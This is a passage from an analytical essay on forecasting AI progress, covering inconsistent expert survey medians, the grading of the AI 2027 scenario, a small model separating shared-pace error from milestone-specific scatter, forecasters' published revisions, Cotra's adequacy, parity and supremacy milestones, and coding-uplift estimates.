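The 2023 round also produced the two medians that the AI Futures Project cites against expert polls, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job too, which makes the 69-year gap strange. Earlier rounds had longer gaps, with medians of 2061 and 2138 in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022.

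Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ so much. The question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations doesn't. Before answering the question about occupations, people also estimate dates for four specific jobs and name a job they think will be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon or a retail salesperson may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have estimated when society would adopt the machines, although the question asks only when they will be feasible.

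The order respondents gave for individual milestones is also inconsistent. They expected machines that can do every task before machines that could replace surgeons or AI researchers, although the first milestone includes the other two. They also expected AI research to be automated after surgery, and decades after machines could write a good machine learning paper. The AI Futures Project expects the opposite order, in which the superhuman AI researcher is a step toward automating everything else.

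Each respondent may have been consistent, because Grace and colleagues put the questions to different random groups. But a forecaster can't take one date from each group and treat the results as a predicted order of milestones. Even for the every-task milestone alone, people who named a year for a 50% chance gave a median of 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The ranking of the 39 tasks is more trustworthy, since all those questions had the same format.

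In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. On this combined measure, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a reasonable summary of what the experts believe, but averaging the two sets of answers doesn't resolve the contradiction between them.

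### Errors of pace and errors of order

If every milestone arrives a year early, the forecaster misjudged the pace, and a single correction fixes all the dates. Any error that remains after the best single correction is an error of order.

Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what happened, and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, while AI researchers did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

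The typical forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April, about eight months early. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with known answers, Todd's own forecast was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. Moving every forecast eight months earlier would correct the one for the time horizon, but progress in mathematics would still be well over two years early. Moving them all three years earlier would correct the mathematics forecast but make others wrong, including the correct forecast that AI would not have had large effects on employment or economic output by now.

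Todd attributes two of his errors to misjudging the pace of progress. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can rise when each doubling takes about the same time. A third error was expecting a longer gap between AI solving difficult problems with known answers and AI having new mathematical insights. AI did both within months of each other.

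Revisions between surveys were similarly mixed. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents moved 21 of the 32 repeated tasks earlier and 11 later. On average, forecasts moved one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. So views of individual tasks changed more than views of AI progress as a whole, in a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of that spread is probably noise from asking different people.

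### Grading AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's own scoring, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared quantitative predictions from the scenario with events and found that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

In AI 2027, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027, which began 21 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the same events run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70–90%, they would start between March and October 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training computation and staff to slow, and accounting for this moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

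Stretching the scenario's timeline keeps every event in its original order, but the 2025 results were already uneven. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. No single figure is the right summary of results that vary this much. Averaging by category gave the 65%, averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median of those predictions was 84%.

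A forecast's grade can also depend on which of the forecasters' curves is used. Progress on the time horizon was 104% as fast as a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The measures that lagged the scenario also changed over time. In February, AI's contribution to research speed was behind, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level. By November, they placed it five months ahead. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, according to Todd, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion at that point. A forecaster who had slowed every prediction to 65% of the scenario's pace in February would have been badly wrong about both measures.

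One-year forecasts have been similarly uneven, on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of predictions for that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

### Does the order hold among related skills?

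Someone who builds chains of milestones can reply that the order should be much more reliable for a coder and an AI researcher, who share most of their skills, than for unrelated tasks such as laundry and number theory, since robots also need hardware and physical practice. The 2023 table fits this reply well, because all 7 wrong pairs compare a physical task with software or mathematics.

But the table can't test the other half of the reply. AI has clearly reached none of the three physical tasks, and it has reached all of the software and mathematics tasks whose status is clear, so the order within each family can't be known until somebody dates the arrivals. The longer list from 2016 is more useful. If one sorts its milestones into language, games, vision, music, robotics, and mathematics and code, Levermore's judgments give the order of 39 untied pairs within a family. The respondents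 had 14 of those wrong (36%), compared with 43 of 123 pairs across families (35%). In early 2023, the predicted order was therefore no more reliable among related tasks than among distant ones. The families are rough and a few milestones could go in either of two, but moving them changes the result very little.

Forecasts for coding tests also missed in both directions. Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was above the average expert forecast, but AI reached 53% a year before the deadline. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters in the 2025 survey expected 88% by the end of that year, but the best score was 81%.

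Mathematics better supports the reply, because the contest did come before the Millennium Prize problem, but the predicted gap was far too long. Respondents in 2023 had put at least 17 years between the two, whereas AI went from 40% on FrontierMath to a Millennium Prize solution in about nine months. For a forecast that relies on a chain of milestones, an error that large is nearly as damaging as getting the order wrong.

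So the record supports a weaker version of the reply. The most striking reversals have been between very distant skills, such as mathematics and robotics, and a forecaster should not infer much about one from the other. But forecasters can't safely assume the order of closely related skills either. The skills of a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher are closer than most pairs in these surveys, yet AI has already taken an early lead in designing experiments, a skill expected to come later.

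## How far to move the date and widen the range

AI's early lead in designing experiments might reflect faster progress in general or something specific to that skill. A forecaster who can't tell which still has to decide how far to move the other dates and how much to widen their ranges. A small model with invented numbers helps with both decisions.

### Two kinds of error

The model splits the error in each rung's date into two parts. Shared-pace error moves all the dates by the same amount, as when investment falls sharply or a new training method improves every skill at once. Rung-specific scatter affects only one rung's date, perhaps because companies found that skill easy to train or because the forecaster misjudged how much ability the rung requires.

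actual date of a rung = forecast date + shared-pace error + that rung's scatter

Both errors follow bell curves centered on zero. The shared-pace error has a standard deviation of 2 years. The forecaster doesn't know the standard deviation of the scatter, and starts out thinking 1 year and 2 years are equally likely. The same standard deviation applies to every rung, but each rung gets its own independent draw.

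A forecaster expects milestone A in year 2, B in year 5 and C in year 8, and cares mostly about C. Before any of them arrives, C's date has a standard deviation of 2.55 years, and its 80% interval is about 6.5 years wide.

Bell curves are a simplification. They give A a 21% chance of arriving before the date of the forecast, and they lack the long late tail of most real forecasts. Measuring the errors as percentages of the waiting time would fix both problems but make the arithmetic harder to follow.

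### What the order alone teaches

Suppose the forecaster learns that B came before A, but not when either arrived. This could happen if a company revealed two systems on the same day and said only which it had built first. For B to come first, A's scatter has to exceed B's by more than three years. The shared-pace error doesn't affect the order, because it moves both rungs by the same amount.

The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single draw, so it is 1.41 years if scatter is small and 2.83 if it is large. A difference of more than three years then has a probability of 0.017 with small scatter and 0.144 with large scatter. The two were equally likely at the start, so

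chance that scatter is large = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.017) ≈ 90%

C's median stays in year 8 because the reversal gives no information about the shared pace, and C's own scatter is as likely to be positive as negative. C's standard deviation rises from 2.55 to 2.77 years, and its 80% interval widens from about 6.5 years to 7.1. The chance that C arrives by year 5 rises from 12% to 14%, as does the chance that it arrives in year 11 or later.

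That change is modest, even though the reversal is striking, because most of the uncertainty about C is about the shared pace, which the reversal doesn't affect.

A reversal between two milestones with similar forecast dates is even weaker evidence of large scatter. If the forecaster had expected B in year 3, only a year after A, the reversal would raise the chance of large scatter to 60% instead of 90%.

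Each pair that arrives in the expected order is also evidence, but weak evidence. If A comes before B, the chance of large scatter falls only from 50% to 47%. It would take about fifteen separate pairs, each three years apart and in the expected order, to cancel one reversal. A forecaster who remembers the reversals and forgets the other pairs will therefore make ranges too wide. Averaged over both possible outcomes, learning the order does not change C's variance (the square of its standard deviation), because the small chance of a noticeable widening balances the large chance of a tiny narrowing.

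### What the dates teach

Usually the forecaster also knows when B arrived. Say it was year 2, three years early. Some of that earliness probably came from the shared pace, and that part applies to C as well:

share of the error to pass on = shared variance / (shared variance + scatter variance)

The share is 4/5 with small scatter, which moves C 2.4 years earlier, and 4/8 with large scatter, which moves it 1.5 years earlier. A forecaster who isn't sure which applies should move C about 1.9 years earlier.

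But that calculation ignores A, which the forecaster also expected in year 2. If a faster shared pace had brought everything forward by about two years, A should already have arrived. If A is still missing when B arrives, C should move only about 0.6 years earlier. A's absence therefore cuts the revision by more than two-thirds, even though A isn't late by its own forecast.

If A then arrives in year 3, one year late, the two milestones are one year early on average. With two milestones observed, the scatter partly cancels and the share of that average error to pass on to C rises to 8/9 or 2/3, so C moves about 0.7 years earlier. If A takes until year 5, the two milestones have swapped dates, so their average error is zero and C shouldn't move.

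Companies announce when a model matches human experts at something, but not when a capability expected this spring fails to appear. A forecaster who revises only after announcements will therefore keep moving the date earlier than the full evidence supports.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance of large scatter | Mean date of C | Standard deviation of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 8.0 | 2.55 |
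| B before A, no dates | 90% | 8.0 | 2.77 |
| A before B, no dates | 47% | 8.0 | 2.53 |
| B in year 2, ignoring A | 53% | 6.1 | 2.05 |
| B in year 2, A still missing | 89% | 7.4 | 2.26 |
| B in year 2, A in year 3 | 90% | 7.3 | 2.22 |
| B in year 2, A in year 5 | over 99% | 8.0 | 2.31 |
| A in year 2, B in year 5 | 30% | 8.0 | 1.62 |

Every row with dates has a smaller standard deviation than the first row, including the rows with a reversal. When the forecaster knows how large the scatter is, observing a rung always narrows the range, however surprising its date. Seeing B reduces the standard deviation of C from 2.24 to 1.34 years if the scatter is small, and from 2.83 to 2.45 years if it is large. B's date gives information about the shared pace, and in this model that information is equally precise whether B arrives early or late. A surprising date can widen the range only by making the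 forecaster think the scatter is larger.

When arrival dates are included, both effects operate at once. The standard deviation of C falls to 1.62 years if two rungs arrive exactly on time, but only to 2.22 years if they arrive in the wrong order, in years 2 and 3. The reversal removes about two-thirds of the precision that two arrivals would normally add.

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range for the automated coder. The group replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the range could easily widen. It thought widening was more likely if the dates moved later. Growth in computing power and staff slows further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed covers more calendar years. The small model misses this effect because it treats every year alike.

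### Where the numbers would come from

A forecaster can estimate the scatter fairly easily by averaging the errors of the rungs that have resolved and measuring how far each error lies from that average. The shared pace is much harder to estimate, because ten rungs that resolve over the same two years provide ten readings of the scatter but only one of the shared pace. Todd found that nearly every forecast from the previous 18 months had been too slow. For estimating the shared pace, those misses count mostly as one error that many people shared.

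The standard deviation chosen for the shared pace greatly affects how far the date should move. Suppose it is 1 year. If scatter is small, the forecaster should move the date earlier by half the amount by which B came early, and if scatter is large, by a fifth. With a standard deviation of 4 years, the shares are 94% and 80%. The conclusion about order is safer because it doesn't depend on the shared pace.

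The multiplier that Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate when they grade *AI 2027* is the closest thing to a shared-pace estimate in use. It stretches all the waiting times by the same proportion, so the error in years is larger for later milestones. At 75% of the expected pace, a milestone two years away slips by eight months, and one eight years away slips by two years and eight months. This is probably more realistic than moving every date by the same amount, at least when the cause is a lasting change in the speed of research. A fixed shift makes more sense if AI is further along than the forecaster thought but moving at the expected speed.

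### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the forecaster knows which rung came first. But a test might have been too easy, or somebody might have misread the result. If there is a 10% chance of getting the order wrong, a reported reversal is more likely to be a mistake than real, because a true reversal has only about an 8% chance to begin with. Such a report raises the chance of large scatter to 65% instead of 90%, and the standard deviation of C to only 2.64 years.

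An error rate of 10% is hardly pessimistic for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model beat human experts at designing experiments, but the models that Baig and colleagues tested were worse than researchers at judging research proposals. Whether AI has reached human-level research taste therefore depends on which task counts as the test.

The required success rate can matter just as much. Earlier this year, Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. A milestone that needs a one-year horizon on those tasks could therefore arrive in 2026 or much later, depending on the success rate required, which people often don't state.

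Benchmarks may also mislead forecasters about work inside companies. Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures at 80% success, and 114 times as long as Google's. Impossible requests may explain part of the difference, but a forecaster still has reason to hesitate before using a benchmark result to declare a milestone reached. Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so test errors may become more common.

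The model also assumes that rungs don't affect one another. But if A would speed up research, a delay in A directly delays C. Suppose A doubles the pace of research, and C needs six more years of work at the old pace after A's expected date. C should then follow A by three years. If A comes two years late, researchers do two years of that work at the old pace. The remaining four years' worth takes two years with A's help, so C arrives a year late. More generally, if a rung multiplies the pace of research by m, each year it is late delays the next rung by 1 − 1/m years.

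An early speedup has the opposite effect, which can be large. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before full coding automation, and that change made its median date for the coder about two years later. Forecasters should add this effect separately because it changes how quickly the remaining work gets done, and the formula for passing on errors covers only what B's date reveals about the pace that already existed.

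The forecast needs another correction if C by definition includes everything in A, because C then can't arrive before A. Once B has arrived before A, the model gives C about a 6% chance of arriving before A as well. In the futures where C comes before A, the forecaster has to move C to A's date, which makes C's mean date slightly later.

Finally, the model assumes the same scatter for every milestone, but a reversal between A and B justifies a wider range for C only if C is a similar kind of milestone. Reversals between mathematics and robotics are therefore weak grounds for widening the range of possible times between an AI coder and an AI researcher.

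### Revising a forecast step by step

The same reasoning works without the invented numbers. The steps below apply it to research taste, using the settings Kokotajlo chose in December 2025.

1. *Find the old dates for both rungs.* Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In his settings, AI would match the median company researcher's taste in May 2030, about half a year later.
2. *Decide how much of the rung has arrived, and how reliable the evidence is.* By August 2026, AI had matched human experts at designing experiments on checkable tasks. That is only part of taste, since nobody has shown that AI matches people at choosing problems.
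3. *Check the definitions.* Since a superhuman AI researcher must also be an automated coder, the forecaster should compare the two skills, taste and coding, instead of the two milestones.
4. *Measure the error of every rung, including those that haven't arrived.* If designing experiments stood for all of taste, taste would be almost four years early. The automated coder was still missing, but Kokotajlo's December median for it was still about three years away, so its absence is only weak evidence against a faster shared pace.
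5. *Use direct evidence about the target first.* Passing on between half and four-fifths of the error would move the coder two or three years earlier. That would make sense for a forecaster who knew nothing else about coding. In August, forecasters could already observe how much AI was speeding up software engineers, so the taste result should have moved the coder far less.
6. *Add causal effects separately.* Better taste makes research faster, but only if companies let AI choose their experiments.
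7. *Revise the scatter.* The two dates were so close that the order means almost nothing. With the model's numbers, this reversal raises the chance of large scatter from 50% to 54%. If taste really was four years early and coding was not, that would be much better evidence of large scatter.
8. *Remove anything already in the forecast.* News that confirms what the forecaster believed shouldn't move the date again.

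People easily forget the last step when a report gets a lot of attention. Mowshowitz thought the revisions after METR's November report went in the right direction but that many were overdue. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. For readers who had taken those descriptions seriously, the report added an outside check and a somewhat better estimate, which justifies a smaller change to their forecasts than to the forecasts of readers who had ignored the companies. Mowshowitz also worried that some people had gone too far and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

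### How forecasters adjust by hand

Published revisions rarely separate shared pace from scatter. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so they shifted TED-AI by essentially as much as the automated coder.

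One reason for the revision was that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. That is evidence about the pace of progress, so it is reasonable to apply most of that part of the revision to the date. Another reason, which accounts for roughly six months, was that Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. This judgment concerns only one milestone, but it moved TED-AI too because the model counts later milestones from the coder. The impressive coding of Opus 4.6 gives little reason to think that matching the best experts in law or biology takes less ability.

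The forecasters also adjust the model's output for things it omits. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 for the arrival of the automated coder. He moved the median less than two years later, to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, to 2085, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because data might be harder to obtain than it assumes.

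He based his argument on experience with the *AI 2027* model, which had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder. His instinct had been to say 2030, and he thought 2030 had come to look more accurate. In August he moved his dates later again for the same reason, but by less than he had for the *AI 2027* model, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Unknown mistakes are a good reason to widen a range, but they justify a later median only if mistakes usually make forecasts too early. They may, since obstacles are easy to leave out of a model, and correcting the known bugs in the *AI 2027* model moved its dates later. But models also leave out things that speed progress up, and most of the forecasts in Todd's record of the past 18 months were too slow. By November, Lifland himself expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If he is right, the coder will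 probably have arrived before December 2028, and the old model's date will have been closer than the one he preferred by instinct.

In the same month that Lifland first adjusted the new model, Kokotajlo kept his model's median and widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of AI progress going "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. According to the small model, this is the right response for a forecaster who trusts the center of a forecast but has lost confidence in its precision.

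Halstead's revision in August is harder to classify. He lowered his model's probability of the automated coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Widening a range lowers the probability of arrival by any date after the median, so these two changes don't show whether he also moved the median. His probabilities for dates before the median would show this, because widening the range raises them and a delay lowers them.

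The AI Futures Project lists his reasons for both a later and an earlier date. He thought unknown factors should move the median later, and that AI's judgment and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back coding. In favor of an earlier date, he expected companies to spend more on computing than the model's December figures assumed, and he took the early taste results as evidence that the coder would arrive earlier.

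The size of Halstead's adjustment is easier to understand as the chance of a single obstacle. If there is a one-in-eight chance that some problem keeps the automated coder from arriving before 2035, and the model is right otherwise, 70% becomes 61% and 90% becomes 79%. Disagreeing with Halstead about that one-in-eight chance is more useful than merely feeling that 60% is wrong.

Halstead separately adjusted the gap between the automated coder and TED-AI. He limited how long the gap could last, and in a quarter of the simulation runs he also required it to last at least six months, to allow for steps in real AI research that have to happen one after another. The adjustment doesn't change the coder's date.

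Davidson gave the most detailed breakdown of a surprise. After METR's November report, he divided the feedback loop of AI improving AI into three links. He concluded that better models had increased the amount of research labor much more than he had expected. He was only slightly more convinced that extra labor could replace computing power for experiments, and he thought that a given amount of research effort was producing somewhat more progress than before. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise at least one of these estimates. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should attribute more of it to the increase in progress per unit of research effort.

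He moved strongly toward an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

### Three methods with the same answer

In August, Kokotajlo made the opposite adjustment to Halstead's. Lifland and colleagues explain that the group had begun to estimate the automated coder's arrival in three ways, using METR's time horizon, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. Under Kokotajlo's estimates the three dates were nearly the same, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast. He also moved it a month earlier, because the coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the events in *AI 2027* unfolded at 75% of their original pace.

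The methods' agreement depended on the inputs chosen. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers 2 times as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times, and that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the coder around May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Reasonable changes to the inputs can therefore move this method's date by half a year, and the other methods' dates by more.

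Still, one person chose the inputs to all three. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and the group said they had tried not to look at results while choosing. They acknowledged they might have leaned toward their existing views anyway, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly in deference to Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, so the forecasters' estimates aren't independent of one another either.

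The time-horizon method leaves the most room for this kind of bias, since changing a single parameter moved its date by 21 years in Kwa's test. Its agreement with two other methods therefore depends heavily on the value chosen for that parameter.

The three methods also rely mostly on the same model. Each one estimates how capable an automated coder has to be, and the model then predicts how quickly AI will reach that capability. All three therefore share its forecasts of computing power and staff, and its assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Even the comparison with *AI 2027* is only partly independent, because the grade includes revenue and Kokotajlo helped to write the scenario.

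Here too, averaging methods reduces their separate errors but not the error they share. Suppose each method's date has a shared error and a separate error, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. A single method then has a standard deviation of 2.83 years. If all of that error were separate, averaging three methods would reduce it to 1.63. With the shared error it falls only to 2.31, and even an unlimited number of such methods couldn't bring it below 2. Close agreement between methods suggests that their separate errors are small, but it doesn't show how large the shared error is.

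So Kokotajlo had some reason to be more confident about how capable an automated coder has to be, but much less reason to be more confident about the date. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported a research speedup that had less than a 4% chance under his version of the model. The surprise was about how much AI speeds up research, an assumption all three methods shared.

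## Milestones that need no fixed order

A forecaster could judge how close AI is to doing a company's research by estimating how much progress would slow if every researcher stopped working. The estimate doesn't depend on whether AI masters coding or research taste first. Cotra (2026) turned this thought experiment into a set of forecasting targets in *Six milestones for AI automation*. She had previously counted AI research as fully automated once firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She called that threshold arbitrary and thought a different definition could easily double or triple the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

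### Removing the people

Every major industry today would produce nothing if all the people stopped working. Farm machinery greatly increases a farm's output, but it would stand idle without people to operate it. Cotra defines three thresholds for the end of this dependence on people and applies them to AI research and AI production. AI production covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems.

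| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone make some progress, however slow | AIs and robots alone produce something, however little |
| Parity | Research would slow more without the AIs than without the people | Production would fall more without the AIs than without the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without the people | Production would rise without the people |

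Computers have already reached supremacy in chess, meaning that a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner.

In symbols, each threshold compares what AIs produce alone with something else:

adequacy: AIs alone > 0

parity: AIs alone > people alone

supremacy: AIs alone > people and AIs together

Within one sector, parity can't come before adequacy, because the output of people alone can't be negative. Supremacy can't come before parity unless AI makes people less productive than they would be without it. This order follows from the definitions, though all three milestones could arrive at the same time.

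The adequacy and parity milestones also apply whichever skills AI learns first. Suppose one AI codes superbly but picks poor experiments, while another picks excellent experiments but codes clumsily. Either AI, working without people, could keep research going at a tenth of its current pace, while people without AI could keep it going at half. Both AIs have reached adequacy but not parity, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide which is more advanced.

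No such rule connects research with production. Cotra expects research to come first because AIs that had reached research supremacy could probably learn new skills from far less data, including mining, electrical engineering and operating robots. She thinks automating production would then mainly require deploying enough AI and building enough machines for it to control. People dispute this causal link. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died, which would require at least adequacy in production. Cotra considers this nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. If Lee is right, AI could reach research supremacy and still depend on people to build its chips.

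The dates for the research milestones also build on one another. In April 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that research adequacy would probably arrive within a couple of years. She guessed that parity would take another couple of years and that supremacy would follow within a year of parity, because the equivalent of millions of researchers would then be improving AI instead of thousands. The definitions fix the order of the milestones but not the time between them, so she had to estimate it, much as the *AI 2027* forecasters did.

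The milestones are harder to observe than to define. No company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it, so adequacy could pass unnoticed. Cotra thought in April that teams of AI agents left alone would get stuck and bring research to a halt within weeks. But she also allowed that tens of thousands of them, writing a lot of bad code for years, might advance the field a little, so whether that counts as adequacy depends on how long the observer is willing to wait.

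Parity has a different weakness because it also depends on people's abilities. If engineers forget how to work without AI, or let it write code that nobody else can follow, losing the AIs will hurt more even if the AIs have not improved. A company could test both thresholds on a small scale by giving some projects to AIs alone and others to people alone, but all of those projects would go more slowly.

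### Coding uplift

The automated coder is a parity milestone for coding alone, because a company that has one would rather lose its engineers than its AI. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has preferred to estimate its arrival date from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, rather than from METR's time horizon.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

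months to the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the end, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. Getting from 2 to 20 would therefore take about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

The final uplift is a guess, but the date depends on it much less than on the other inputs. In the full AI Futures Model, the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 in the median case. The forecasters expected the true figure to be somewhat lower because the model leaves out the use of AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people. Using 32 in the formula delays the automated coder by less than four months.

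| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 | May 2028 |
| Final uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The last three rows span more than two and a half years, and each uses a figure that Kokotajlo considered. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The range from 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a METR study, which METR thought gave too low a result because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. He also drew on Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was making research labor as a whole 1.7 times as productive, which suggests a higher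 figure for coding alone.

The growth rate also relies on surveys. Lifland and colleagues say the uplift reported by Anthropic employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after the correction for an unusually strong model. The forecasters argued that exaggeration wouldn't affect this rate much unless it was getting worse. But the surveys aren't really comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Small errors also change the rate a lot when uplift is close to 1. If the true starting figure was 1.5, the excess took 2.7 months to double instead of two.

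Epoch AI tried to measure uplift without asking engineers. It took the code that 41 core contributors had added to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had language models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with rising uplift, but the estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

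The method tracks total coding speed, so the trend doesn't depend on whether AI learns to fix bugs or to plan large projects first. Order matters again at the end, because the forecaster still has to say which uplift corresponds to AI that can replace the engineers. Farming shows that a large uplift can fall short of replacement. Cotra estimates that giving up farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, so the machines provide more than a tenfold uplift, yet they haven't even reached adequacy. Similarly, AI could make engineers 20 times as fast and still be useless without them if they kept doing some small part of the job that it couldn't.

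The full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% instead of leveling off just below it, and that the excess doubles faster as the automated coder gets closer. Halstead's worry about AI's judgment and alignment applies here too. Problems with both have already lowered uplift, so the trend partly reflects them. But it will bend downward if judgment and alignment lag and nothing can substitute for them.

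A measure of coding uplift will also miss an early arrival outside coding. If AI becomes excellent at choosing experiments, engineers don't type or debug any faster. In a July research note, METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to connect the two:

research output = coding^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time that goes into coding. If AI makes coding 20 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other work, output rises 4.5-fold when β is a half, but only 2.1-fold when it is a quarter. Any help with the other work would raise output further. A forecaster could track the uplift on all research labor instead, but then couldn't tell which skill was responsible. Davidson makes this point about METR's November report, noting that the speedup at Anthropic could have come from unexpectedly useful coding, better performance at research itself, or something else.

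The AI Futures Project's revenue method depends even less on particular skills. The leading AI company's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year at first, so a guess that was ten times too low would make the date 14 to 17 months too early, or more if growth slowed. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. A model used only for a company's own research earns nothing directly, even if it greatly speeds up that research.

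The forecasts remained imprecise under both methods, and the forecasters still disagreed. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### A record of every task

For several years, people expected AI to take over the engineering side of AI research before it took over coming up with ideas. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering the easier of the two to automate and predicted that coding would come first. A regular record of what AI was doing in each part of the job would have shown whether that order was holding.

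Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes such a record. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its task descriptions are too coarse for AI research. For example, one task for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

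Epoch AI's replacement lists more than 60 tasks in six categories. The operations category covers monitoring training runs, keeping large chip clusters healthy, and keeping models available to customers. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 1, AI is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, and at 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

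Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts might be automated at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about them.

Suppose a company published these invented ratings:

| Task | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code for experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Choose the next experiment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
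| Rescue a failing training run | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

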